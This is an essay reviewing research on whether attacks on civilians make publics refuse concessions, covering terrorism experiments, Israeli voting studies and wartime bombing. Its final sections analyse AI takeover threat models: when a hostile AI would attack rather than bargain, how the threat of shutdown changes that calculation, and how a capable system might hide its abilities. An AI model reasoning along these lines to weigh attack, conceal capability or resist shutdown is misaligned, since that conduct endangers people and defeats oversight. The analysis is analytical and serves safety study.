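A leader who refused to free a prisoner and then faced nine more attacks was about twice as popular as one who freed the prisoner and got peace. Gottfried concludes that leaders may have good political reasons to refuse even when a group can be trusted to stop attacking. He estimates that if each attack reduced support by the same amount, a campaign would have to be about three times as intense in Lebanon, and four times as intense in the United States, before refusing hurt a leader as much as conceding.

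The broken promise mattered little in the United States, where further attacks lowered a leader's approval by 13 points whether the leader had conceded or refused. In Lebanon, approval fell by 20 points for a leader who had conceded and 14 for one who had refused, so betrayal may have added to the loss there. In both countries, most of the objection to conceding remained when the group kept its word.

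These results have other possible explanations. People may have judged the leader by what he could have known at the time, and trusting a terrorist's promise can look reckless even if the promise is kept. They may also have expected the group to return later or other groups to copy it. The experiments show that concessions to terrorists are unpopular, but since every version began with a fatal bombing, we can't tell whether people would have been more willing to free the prisoner for a group that had harmed nobody.

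Gottfried's results partly address Young's worry about American samples. Lebanon had been through a 15-year civil war and a long series of bombings and kidnappings, but Lebanese respondents disliked the concession about as much as Americans did. Gottfried asked only about approval, though, so the worry still applies to the inference about attackers' aims.

Much of the opposition to concessions may come from a general rule that people hold before they hear about any particular group. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, first told 301 Americans only that terrorists abduct people and threaten to kill them unless the authorities give in. Participants' average agreement that the government should never concede was about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers note that conceding makes a safe release more likely but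 also encourages more abductions, so the fear that concessions invite imitators has some basis.

But across their three studies, Mertes and colleagues found that most people had considered only one side of the choice about whether to concede, or understood it incompletely. Support for conceding rose when people learned of its benefits, and was higher when the benefits outweighed the costs. This suggests that opposition to conceding is not entirely fixed, and that at least some people consider what a concession would achieve.

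However, *War as a moral imperative (not just practical politics by other means)*, by Ginges and Atran, reports one survey and five experiments in the United States, Nigeria and the Middle East. People's judgements about using deadly violence against another group depended remarkably little on how likely it was to succeed. Someone who thinks this way might reject a deal with killers as wrong in itself, and their estimate of how likely the killers were to be maximalist would then matter little.

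### Power and a record of restraint

Abrahms treats the loss of trust as a by-product of violence. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that it can happen without psychological bias or killing. A coercer powerful enough to carry out its threat easily can just as easily make further demands after the target complies. They also object that in Abrahms's account, whatever makes a threat more credible must make the assurance of leaving the target alone less credible. They argue that a coercer can improve its assurance separately, by building a record of leaving alone those who comply.

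In a March 2018 experiment, 1,028 Americans imagined that they were advising the government in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. All of them read that China had divided another group of islands with Vietnam in 2020. Some read that China had kept to that deal, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

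To measure belief in the threat, Cebul and colleagues asked how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused its demand. To measure belief in the assurance, they asked how likely China was to do so even if the United States gave in. Both answers were on five-point scales. Resistance was on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The average effects were as follows:

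| | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater power made the assurance less credible, but it raised the credibility of the threat by about twice as much. Overall, a stronger China met less resistance. The researchers note that this could change in another crisis. Their respondents initially thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still persuade them. A coercer whose threats everyone already believes would gain little from more power and might only make its assurances less credible.

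A record of restraint improved the assurance by more than military superiority damaged it, without weakening the threat. But every respondent read either that China had kept its deal or that it had broken it. No version left Vietnam out, so we can't tell whether good behaviour gained China trust or bad behaviour lost it. If the effect came mostly from lost trust, a coercer with a poor record may find it much harder to repair its reputation than these figures suggest.

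China kills nobody in this scenario, so the results support the general point about assurances but don't show how civilian deaths affect them. An armed group would also find it hard to match China's record of five quiet years after a deal, because many armed groups have never been offered a deal that they could keep.

### From written scenarios to real crises

Survey respondents have not lost anyone in the attack they read about and may soon forget it, so researchers have tried to make their stories more vivid. Gottfried showed every respondent a photograph of a real attack and took the wording of the demand from a real terrorist statement. Wayne deceived her respondents because she thought people would react less strongly to a story they knew was hypothetical. To check her results against real events, she also analysed 922,217 tweets from the week after each of 16 deadly attacks in the United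 States. Angry words were significantly more common than anxious ones after nine of the attacks, and anxious words were significantly more common after four.

Real attacks may therefore have larger effects than attacks people read about in an experiment. But a short story can also exaggerate an effect. In the hostage experiment, people knew almost nothing about the group except its demand and what it did to its captives, so the killings were bound to affect their judgment strongly. In real conflicts, people have often already made up their minds about the group, so the experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. They also measure opinion within minutes, and the polls from Moscow suggest that at least some hardening wears off within a couple of months.

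Outside experiments, people also hear what politicians say about a concession. When Gottfried's story included praise from the opposition for a concession that had ended the attacks, approval of the leader rose from 24 to 43 per cent in Lebanon and from 27 to 39 per cent in the United States. He sees the same pattern in Israel's 2011 agreement to free more than 1,000 Palestinian prisoners in exchange for Gilad Shalit, a soldier held by Hamas since 2006. Leaders on the left and right mostly supported the deal, as did 79 per cent of Israelis in one poll. A prisoner exchange also requires less trust than most deals, because each side can see at once whether the other has delivered.

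All of these experiments used members of the public, but governments make the decisions. Cebul and colleagues cite research in which elites were more patient than ordinary citizens and better at thinking through what an opponent would do next. They expect officials to draw the same conclusions about power and restraint as the public does, though perhaps more or less strongly. Their results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) studied more directly how the prospect that others won't comply affects elites' preferences for international cooperation. That is a related problem of trust, but it concerns agreements between states rather than demands backed by violence.

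## Votes, rallies and willingness to concede after attacks

Some elections and surveys happen to fall close to a real attack, so researchers can use them to study how people react to real danger. Besides rallying and hardening, people may vote for parties that promise to be tough on the attackers. Writers on terrorism often fail to distinguish these three reactions, but Abrahms's argument depends on hardening, which evidence of a rally or a swing to the right can't establish. A voter who wants a deal may still prefer a hard-liner to negotiate it. Researchers have studied all three reactions in Israel, with mixed results.

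### Votes for hard-line parties

Israel's left-wing and right-wing parties differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, so votes there are some indication of how tough the public wants to be. Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, used differences in when and where attacks happened to estimate their effect on elections. An attack within three months of an election raised the right's share of local votes for the two main blocs by 1.35 percentage points. The shift is small, but the blocs were so evenly matched that it could matter.

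The estimate would be misleading if voters' opinions influenced where attacks took place, for example if armed groups tended to strike towns already moving to the right. *Comment on Claude Berrebi and Esteban F. Klor (2008)* discusses this problem and suggests better ways to handle it.

*Terrorism and voting* (Getmansky and Zeitzoff, 2014) compared the votes of Israeli towns within and outside the range of rockets from Gaza. Palestinian groups there have fired rockets at southern Israel since 2001, and the rockets' range has changed over time. Whether a town was in range at a given election depended on its distance from Gaza and the rockets available, not on how its people voted. The comparison therefore largely avoids mistaking existing political differences between towns for an effect of the rockets. The right's vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in towns within range than in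 towns outside it.

Getmansky and Zeitzoff attribute this to the threat of being hit. Elster (2019), in *Rockets and votes*, finds an effect in the same direction but disagrees about its cause. Elster measured how badly each town had suffered by counting claims for rocket-damaged property, and found that a thousand additional claims raised the right's vote share by about 4 points. In these results, actual rocket fire changed votes, but the threat alone did not.

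These results do not look like voters rallying behind their leaders, because a rally should help whichever party is in government, including a left-wing one. Berrebi and Klor found that the effect of attacks on the vote did not depend on which party held office.

In 2013 Abrahms used such studies as evidence that terrorism strengthens politicians who oppose concessions, such as those in the right-wing Likud party. Klor similarly wrote in an article for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that terror campaigns tend to backfire because they increase support for hawkish parties. But this holds only if a vote for those parties means the same thing as it did before the attacks, and Klor's next study gave reasons to doubt that.

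### Willingness to give up territory

In *Does terrorism work?*, Gould and Klor (2010) used surveys from before each of Israel's six parliamentary elections between 1988 and 2006. About 6,500 Jewish Israelis said whether they would accept giving up territory to the Palestinians in return for peace. For each of 18 districts, the researchers counted the civilians killed in attacks in the year before each election. They then checked whether, when a district's death toll rose, opinion there changed differently from opinion elsewhere. They allowed for lasting differences between districts, changes in national opinion from one election to the next, and respondents' age, education, religiosity and other characteristics.

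When they assumed that each additional death had the same effect, they found nothing. When they let the effect vary with the number of deaths, they found that attacks made people more willing to concede up to a point, after which further deaths made them less willing. For the surveys from 1992 onwards, their estimate of the change in willingness, in percentage points, is 266*x* − 2,716*x*², where *x* is the number of deaths per 1,000 residents. In a city of 500,000 people, this works out as follows:

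| Deaths in the past year | Deaths per 1,000 residents | Change in willingness to concede, compared with no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | +2.4 points |
| 15 | 0.03 | +5.5 points |
| 25 | 0.05 | +6.5 points |
| 40 | 0.08 | +3.9 points |
| 50 | 0.10 | −0.6 points |

In only seven of 102 combinations of district and year had deaths passed the level beyond which more deaths reduced willingness to concede. Jerusalem in 2003 was the only case where attacks had killed so many people that residents were estimated to be less willing to concede than if there had been no attacks. Nationwide, attacks in the year before the 2003 election made the median person 4.2 points more likely to support concessions, about a fifth of the gap between religious and secular Israelis.

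Gould and Klor also found that attacks increased support for right-wing parties, as the earlier studies had. They reconcile this with their finding on concessions by pointing out that the parties had moved. In 1988 Likud's platform ruled out any division of the land and any Palestinian state. By 2009 the party said it was prepared to give up territory for a reliable peace, which arguably put it to the left of Labor's 1988 position. Willingness to concede rose mostly among groups that usually vote for the right, such as religious and less educated people. Support for right-wing parties rose mostly among secular and well-educated groups that usually vote for the left. According to Gould and Klor, these left-leaning voters could vote for the right without becoming more hawkish, because the right had moved towards them and attacks had made security the main issue.

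This is the most serious challenge to Abrahms's argument. The study counts only attacks that killed civilians, and it directly measures attitudes toward concessions. It also covers Israelis, many of whom, according to polls Abrahms cites, believed that the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel. If people who lived near the bombings became more willing to give up land, the third step of his argument failed in a case where it should have held.

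### Whether the Israeli result refutes the argument

Abrahms has mostly used other evidence to dispute the view that terrorism works. In *Does Terrorism Really Work?*, a 2011 review of the research, he concluded that terrorism doesn't help groups achieve their demands and makes target countries less willing to concede. His 2013 article relies on the voting studies and doesn't discuss Gould and Klor's result. Those studies can't refute that result, because Gould and Klor accept that attacks help right-wing parties and dispute only what this means.

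A better reply is that Gould and Klor's method cannot detect an effect that an attack had on all Israelis equally, because it allows for changes in national opinion. Suppose that a bombing in Haifa makes people everywhere in Israel 5 points less willing to concede, because they conclude that the bombers want to destroy the country. Suppose it also makes people in Haifa 4 points more willing, because they now worry about taking the bus and want the attacks to stop. Willingness in Haifa has then fallen by 1 point, but the study would report a rise of 4, because it compares Haifa with the rest of the country.

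This matters because the two effects in the worked example above probably spread differently. The cost of continued conflict, *c*, rises most for people who live near the attacks, as Gould and Klor argue. The belief that the attackers are maximalist, *p*, can rise just as much for someone across the country who sees the bombing on television, and Israel's media are almost all national. Gould and Klor's method is therefore good at measuring the effect of fear and disruption, but could miss much of the inference that Abrahms describes. That gap could also explain why their result conflicts with the regular polls Abrahms cites, in which Israelis as a whole supported the peace process less after attacks.

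Nationally, though, the share of Jewish Israelis willing to make concessions rose from 39 per cent in 1988 to 57 per cent in 2006, although the wording of the question changed during that time. Support for a Palestinian state rose from 26 to 67 per cent. Other influences that led to the Oslo Accords, such as the end of the Cold War, may have contributed, so we can't attribute this trend to the attacks. But anyone who argues that attacks on civilians make a public refuse concessions has to explain why this public became so much more willing to make them during years that included the second intifada.

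The survey question provides part of an explanation. It asked about giving up territory in return for peace, and some people probably answered as if peace were assured. Someone who has just lived through a bombing may want peace more and be willing to give up more for it, but also trust the other side less to deliver it. Such a person would accept the trade in a survey but vote for a hard-liner, which is the combination Gould and Klor found.

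The downward part of the curve may even support Abrahms. Gould and Klor suggest that people who have seen many attacks may change their minds about how rational the attackers are and what they ultimately want. They cite several theoretical models in which a government concedes after a few attacks but refuses after many, because it has come to believe it faces extremists whom a partial concession won't satisfy. This would make sense if Israelis thought a group with limited aims might carry out a few bombings, but only a maximalist one would keep up a campaign as deadly as that of 2002. However, six of the seven cases past the peak come from the 2003 survey, so the evidence that attitudes hardened comes almost entirely from one election. The surveys also didn't ask what respondents thought the attackers wanted.

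Caine (2022) tested Gould and Klor's result again in *Does Terrorism Work?*, extending the period to 2015. Caine did not reproduce it, finding no significant effect of terrorism on attitudes to peace before 2005, but did find significant effects in later surveys. Unlike Gould and Klor, Caine used a new list of attacks, included those that killed nobody, and measured each person's distance from every attack instead of dividing the country into districts. Gould and Klor's result had held when they varied their own method in many ways, such as leaving out Jerusalem and Tel Aviv or counting attacks instead of deaths. Even so, Caine's failure to reproduce it with a different measure of exposure is a reason to be less confident in it.

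Finally, Abrahms's main claim is about what governments do. Gould and Klor point to Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005, under a Likud-led government, as the best example of a policy change after attacks. Caine notes that Israel acted unilaterally partly because many Israelis believed they had no partner for peace. Abrahms would predict this low opinion of the other side, but the government gave up the territory anyway. It didn't have to rely on a promise, because protecting the settlements in Gaza had become expensive and leaving would save that money whether or not the Palestinians kept the peace.

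After Hamas abducted Gilad Shalit in June 2006, support for a further withdrawal, from parts of the West Bank, fell from about half of Israelis to less than a fifth. Many Israelis feared that leaving the West Bank would put all their cities within reach of rockets. This seems closer to Abrahms's account, except that Israelis were judging partly by what had happened after an actual concession.

Gould and Klor compared attacks with no attacks, rather than with strikes on soldiers or peaceful protest. They acknowledge that a more peaceful strategy might have served the Palestinians better. So even if their estimates are correct, Abrahms could be right that groups with limited aims do better when they spare civilians.

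### How far the reactions extend beyond Israel

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* is the broadest summary of public reactions to terrorism, a statistical review of 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. It converts every result into a correlation, where 0 means no relationship between terrorism and an attitude and 1 means a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.13 for hostility towards other groups, such as Muslims or immigrants, 0.13 for conservative attitudes and 0.09 for rally effects. To illustrate the size, Godefroidt calculates that terrorism would move a person's feelings about the Republican party from a neutral 50 to about 57 on a scale from 0 to 100.

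The category of conservative attitudes includes support for military over conciliatory responses to terrorism, but also authoritarian values and support for giving up civil liberties. People can want more surveillance at home and still favour a negotiated settlement abroad, so the average for the category is only weak evidence that attacks make people less willing to concede.

That figure may also be too high. Many of the studies compared people who worry about terrorism with people who don't, and conservatives may worry more to begin with. When researchers looked at exposure to a specific attack, by showing people a news report about it or surveying them before and after it happened, the correlation with conservative attitudes was only 0.07.

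Reactions depended on who the attackers were. Islamist attacks had an average correlation of 0.12 with hostility towards other groups, compared with 0.06 for other attacks. For conservative attitudes, the figures were 0.13 and 0.08. If people judged attackers only by what they did, the attackers' identity would matter less. But researchers have rarely studied non-Islamist terrorism, and only 2 per cent of the results concerned the extreme right. Only seven of the 326 studies came from outside the West and Israel, which is a problem for any general theory because a large share of terrorism happens elsewhere.

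The publics in most of these studies had also experienced few attacks. In *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez used 837 estimates from 170 studies to test whether Western publics have become used to Islamist terrorism and now barely react to it, as some researchers have suggested. They found that the effects shrank over the years, but mainly because so many of the early studies took place in the United States, where reactions were stronger. After they accounted for this and for how each study was done, they found no clear decline.

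They also compared two similar attacks near London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019, using answers from tens of thousands of people who used an online voting guide before each year's election. Both attacks increased support for tougher policies on security and immigration, by similar amounts. So repetition doesn't seem to have weakened the public's reaction, although Britain had only a handful of attacks in those years, far fewer than Israel had during the second intifada.

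### Rallies behind leaders

Rally effects are the least consistent of the reactions. In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described how American presidents became more popular for a while after international events that directly involved the United States. The largest rally that the polling company Gallup has recorded for a president followed September 11, when approval of George W. Bush rose from 51 per cent just before the attacks to 90 per cent two weeks later. It had fallen to around two thirds a year after the attacks, and to a little under 60 per cent by March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. The United States continued to refuse to bargain with al-Qaida after the rally had faded.

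September 11 has also shaped what researchers believe about rallies in general. In Godefroidt's review, studies of those attacks found an average rally effect of 0.22, while all other studies found 0.06. The average was 0.16 in the United States and 0.05 in most other countries. In Israel it was 0.004, even though attacks there help the right in elections. The effect was larger for Republican politicians and for those in office, and largest for Bush. The rally studies were also the only group in which Godefroidt saw much sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings over null ones, so the true average may be lower.

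European evidence is similarly uneven. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) found in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* that much of it came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack in Paris on the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They doubt that people in other places and circumstances will generally rally after an attack.

After an attack, people may blame their leaders as well as the attackers. When Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israelis largely united behind the war, but support for the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, fell because many blamed his government for failing to prevent the attack. Spanish voters removed their government three days after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, and the new government withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. Scholars dispute whether the vote was a concession to the bombers or a punishment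 for how the old government had handled the attack.

Political polarisation could also limit rallies. Bush reached 90 per cent only because most Democrats approved of a Republican president. Suppose that voters are split equally between supporters of the president's party, supporters of the opposition and people who support neither. If 95 per cent of the president's supporters and of the unaligned approve of the president after an attack, but only 10 per cent of opposition supporters do, overall approval will be 67 per cent.

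There is little direct evidence on whether this has happened. Germann and colleagues looked at rally effects separately and found no decline over time, but their studies end in 2019, and they counted national pride and political participation as well as trust in leaders. People might become more patriotic after an attack without thinking any better of a president they dislike. In Wayne's experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently depending on who the attackers were, which suggests they might also disagree about whom to be angry with.

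### Bombed cities

Air raids in the Second World War killed far more civilians than any terrorist campaign has, and planners often hoped survivors would force their governments to give in. German bombers killed more than 40,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, but no strong popular movement for peace emerged. Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, interviewed thousands of Germans about how the raids had affected them.

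The inquiry found that the raids had damaged morale. People in bombed towns were more tired of the war, and had less faith in victory and in their leaders, than people in towns that had not been bombed. But beyond a certain point, heavier bombing did little more to lower morale. Most people went on working as long as they had somewhere to work, and they did not force the government to surrender.

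This failure differs from the one Abrahms describes. The Germans didn't rally to their leaders, and many became more willing to see the war end. But they lived in a police state, where they could do little to end it and took great risks if they tried. Hurting a population to influence its government works only if the population has some influence over that government, which is one reason Pape expected terrorism to work better against democracies.

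The Allies had also announced in January 1943 that they would accept only unconditional surrender. Germans did not have to infer extreme aims from the bombing, because the Allies had already said they meant to destroy the Nazi regime. The bombing of Germany is therefore a poor test of whether killing civilians makes limited aims look extreme.

In his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*, Pape compared air campaigns across the twentieth century and concluded that hurting civilians from the air seldom makes a government yield. In his view, air power coerces only when it convinces a government that its military strategy can't succeed. He applied this even to Japan, whose surrender in 1945 he put down mainly to its leaders' realisation that they could not defend the home islands against an invasion. (Many historians give more weight to the atomic bombs.)

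Pape and Abrahms therefore agree that states rarely gain by killing civilians, but they give different reasons. Pape argued that governments and their peoples will endure enormous suffering to keep territory or independence they value, and that bombing tends to make people angrier with the enemy than with their own leaders. This explanation doesn't require the target to misread its attacker. In the terms of the worked example, *d*, the loss from giving in, is so large that even a terrible *c* doesn't exceed it. The explanation also fits Pape's later expectation that the more ambitious suicide campaigns would fail.

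## Whether the argument carries over to a hostile AI system

The attackers in these campaigns and air raids were people, and their targets knew roughly what people fight over. Suppose instead that the attacker is an AI system whose goals differ from ours but are modest enough that it could get most of what it wants while leaving people in charge of nearly everything. If it openly used force, people would recognise it as an enemy. Governments and companies that compete over AI would have a reason to act together against it, and nobody would trust it to keep a deal. A system that foresaw this should prefer peaceful means, such as trade, persuasion or a campaign for legal rights.

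A rally effect would make a hostile AI system's attack less likely to succeed, because more people would resist. Hardening alone was enough to defeat the groups Abrahms studied, because they needed a concession. An AI system that attacked to take control would be using brute force in Schelling's sense, not coercion. It would not need anyone's agreement, so hardening would matter only if the attack failed, when it would rule out a settlement. Abrahms's argument applies most directly to a system that used limited violence to win something specific, such as a promise not to shut it down.

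### When a system with modest goals would attack

Suppose that peaceful means would give the system a 0.9 chance of achieving 0.6 of its goal, so they are worth 0.54 to it. A successful attack would achieve the whole goal and a failed one nothing, so an attack is worth its chance of success. If people were divided about how to respond, that chance might be 0.6, and the system would do better to attack. If people united, the chance might be 0.3, and peaceful means would be better. But a system powerful enough to have a 0.95 chance even against a united humanity would attack.

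Unity therefore deters only systems in a middle range of power, which could beat a divided world but probably not a united one. The result also depends on how modest the system's goals are. A system that wanted as many resources as it could get might expect peaceful means to achieve only 0.1 of its goal. Peaceful means would then be worth 0.09, so it would attack even with a 0.3 chance of success.

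Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) analyses the choice in similar terms, but also considers how bad failure would be for the system and how strongly it objects to the things it would have to do along the way. Suppose people would respond to a failed attack by retraining the system to work against its goal, and the system counts this as a loss of 0.5. An attack with a 0.6 chance of success is then worth only 0.4, and peaceful means are better even if people are divided. Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for expecting an AI takeover assume the system could succeed very easily and in many ways. If that is true, these other considerations hardly matter.

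How much an AI system gains from staying peaceful depends partly on how people treat it. In a numerical example from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a system discounts the future by 1 per cent per period and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period. Cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward, while taking over is worth 99 periods' reward minus the cost of the fight. The system therefore does better by taking over if the fight would cost less than about 49 periods' reward.

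This assumes that an attack always succeeds. If a failed attack meant permanent shutdown, even an attack with no other drawback would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 51 per cent. But if people became more suspicious and the chance of shutdown rose to 5 per cent per period, a 17 per cent chance of success would be enough. People who hope to deter a system by being ready to shut it down may therefore also leave it with less to lose from a failed attack.

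Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, thinks violent takeover is unlikely. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and expects systems with other goals to join society and argue for legal rights. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett writes that we already live among powerful agents who don't share our values, and that they try to seize everything by force much less often than we would expect from the usual argument for AI takeover. This is a fair point about agents that can check one another's power, but it is less reassuring about a system that could defeat everyone else together.

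Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more worried about what will happen if the law stays as it is. They argue that people and AI systems would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other side did, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and whichever started a fight would lose the benefits of future trade. In the example, these rights would raise the value of peaceful means above 0.54.

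### Goldstein's bargaining model

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains why the two sides might fight even if both would prefer a deal. The model is a version of Fearon's in which the bargaining range is as wide as the share of resources that war would destroy, so we should usually expect peace.

The paper deals with AI systems of roughly human-level power. Much weaker ones would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. These human-level systems could fight without a government of their own. They might start something like a civil war inside existing countries, or one system might act alone.

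Goldstein thinks peace is less likely in a conflict between people and AI than between two states, for three reasons. One is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over, they can find a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 125 per cent. States can base these estimates on each other's armies and past wars. But people and AI have never fought a war, and a score on a test of AI ability does not translate into a chance of victory. Developers also can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems may behave differently in new situations.

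This uncertainty would do little harm if both sides were uncertain in the same way, but Goldstein doubts they would be. People and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, and both have reasons to bluff. Many people also doubt that an AI system could be a real agent, so officials may see nothing to bargain with. If officials feel certain of winning, they value war at 0.8 of the total and will offer the system at most 0.2. A system that thought it had more than a one in four chance of winning would then prefer to fight.

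Goldstein's next reason is a commitment problem caused by shifts in power. Suppose that an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and will have an 80 per cent chance next year. The winner gets both years' resources, and war destroys a fifth of them. If people fight now, they can expect 0.72 of each year's resources, or 1.44 years' worth altogether. If they wait, the system might let them have everything this year. But next year it could expect 0.64 from fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.36. Waiting is worth at most 1.36 to them, so they do better by attacking now.

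This leaves both sides worse off. The system can expect only 0.16 from a war this year, so it would gladly promise to take a total of, say, 0.4 over the two years, leaving people with 1.6. But next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. Goldstein expects large shifts in power because developers keep training systems with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to improve themselves. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones because the sides have less time to adjust the terms of a deal.

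Some concessions would shift power. A system would become weaker if it agreed to let people keep an off-switch, and stronger if people let it improve itself. Either concession would change what each side could demand afterwards, so a stable compromise on these issues is hard to find.

The last reason concerns how a war might escalate. Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by settling on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, which each side expects the other to respect. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and its enemy gets 0. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

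Boundaries work best when both sides have something similar to lose. A country that spares its enemy's cities can hope the enemy will spare its own, but an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory. Its data centres may even stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating such boundaries on purpose, for example by clearly separating civilian from military AI or by giving AI systems a territory of their own. People would have to trust AI systems a good deal before agreeing to give them territory.

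### What an attack would add

An open attack might ease the first of these problems. It would show people some of what the system could do, and officials who had felt certain of winning might become less sure. That could create a bargaining range where none existed, which is the benefit that Kydd and Walter see in terrorism. But the information would go out of date as soon as anyone improved the system. If the attack failed, people might also become too confident about defeating the next one.

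An attack would make the commitment problem worse. Goldstein notes that a rising power may have less reason to demand new terms if it is content with the existing ones, but a system that has attacked is plainly not content. If it was willing to attack with a 30 per cent chance of winning, people should expect it to attack again when its chance reaches 80 per cent. They would want to shut it down, or at least keep the ability to do so, and the system could hardly agree to either. If it had killed civilians, they would also have reason to expect a total war and to stop limiting their own response.

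A coercive attack would therefore probably make the system's assurance less credible by more than it made the threat more credible, as in the credibility paradox. The effect could be larger than for a human group, because people would already have more reason to doubt that the system would keep its word as it grew stronger.

### How people might interpret the attack

For any of this to happen, people would have to believe that an AI system had attacked them. It may be hard to tell who or what caused a disaster, and a system could be following the orders of a criminal or a government. Public opinion can harden despite such uncertainty, as it did in Russia after the 1999 bombings, without proof of who was responsible. With an AI system, though, there would be several human suspects, including the company that built it, the person using it and any rival state with a motive.

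Studies have had mixed results on whether people blame AI systems more than humans for harm. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. It also cites one in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm resulted, they blamed an AI system less than a person or a company, perhaps because they were looking for a human to hold responsible.

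People would also have to think that the system acted deliberately. Jones and Harris held that observers infer a motive from an act only if the actor seems to have had a choice. If a system cuts off a city's water, some people may see a decision and others a fault. This question came up repeatedly in the incidents of 2026. People who see a fault will demand repairs or compensation, and they have no reason to infer any aims, extreme or limited. On this point Abrahms's argument is weaker for AI than for terrorism, because people recognize a bombing campaign as deliberate.

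Once people accepted that the attack was deliberate, they might infer extreme aims more readily than they do from terrorism. They know what human separatists want and can imagine wanting it themselves. If an AI system attacked without stating a demand, they could judge its aims only by the damage. If it did state a demand, they might dismiss it because they would know that such systems can write persuasively on any subject. They would also have few examples of AI systems that used force and then stopped when they got what they asked for.

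Good behaviour before the attack might not do much to convince people that an AI system's aims are limited, either. A terrorist group's restraint is some evidence of limited aims, but Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows how this inference can fail. If people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable, such systems are fairly rare, and hiding an ability takes little effort and is hard to detect, then every highly capable system gains by hiding its ability, whatever its goals.

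A system that seems weak and peaceful could be harmless, or it could be waiting until it is strong enough to act. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, a record of restraint made China's assurance more believable. But a system's good conduct while people can still switch it off is only weak evidence of what it will do once they can't.

Attacks by terrorist organisations and AI systems also differ in how reasonable it is to suspect others of sharing the attacker's aims. Many Israelis wrongly attributed Hamas's aims to Palestinians in general. If one copy of an AI model attacked people, it would be more reasonable to suspect the other copies, because they would share the same training. The copies might still behave differently if users had given them different instructions, but few people would want to test this.

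Suspicion could easily spread to unrelated systems too. Manoli and colleagues asked Americans to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind at work, or one that installed ordinary software. In the first study, with 720 people, the sabotage lowered opinions of the assistant and of similar assistants, whether chatbot or human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name. Sabotage by the AI still made people think worse of AIs in general, but sabotage by the human did not make them think worse of humans in general.

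Office sabotage is much less serious than a lethal attack, and the researchers asked about morality, not about aims or concessions. Still, the result suggests that peaceful systems would suffer for what a violent one did, which could undermine deterrence. In the earlier example, peaceful means were worth 0.54 to the system. If another system's attack made people so hostile that the first system's chance of a peaceful deal fell from 0.9 to 0.4, peaceful means would be worth only 0.24 to it. An attack with a 0.3 chance of success would then be the better choice, even against a united humanity. People could prevent this by continuing to deal with systems that had done no harm, but they would need a way to identify them.

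### Dependence and overwhelming power

Many people and companies depend on AI systems for their work, whereas few targets of terrorism depend on their attackers. Users might be slow to turn off a dangerous system, and governments might worry about falling behind rivals that kept using it. In the terms of the earlier example, dependence raises *c*, the cost of continuing the conflict, and so makes concession more attractive. Dependence could also split people who would otherwise unite.

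The system may also need people. Mohseni models a system that doesn't care about people and shares resources with them only if it has to. People then have two kinds of leverage: the output the system would lose without their help and the damage they could do to it if talks failed. A deal can leave them better off than before AI existed only if these two together exceed the share of resources they need for that.

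Suppose that people need 10 per cent of the resources. If the system would lose 20 per cent of its output without people, and they could destroy another 2 per cent, their leverage is 22 per cent and such a deal may be possible. If the system became more independent and would lose only 5 per cent without them, their leverage would fall to 7 per cent, less than the 10 per cent they need.

In the same model, unity matters for another reason. If several groups of people can supply what the system needs, they undercut each other, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. A coalition that controls the supply can hold out for more. An attack that drove people into such a coalition would lower the system's chance of victory and force it to give more in return for human help. While the system still needs people, it has reason to keep them divided, and peaceful means are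 better suited to that than violence.

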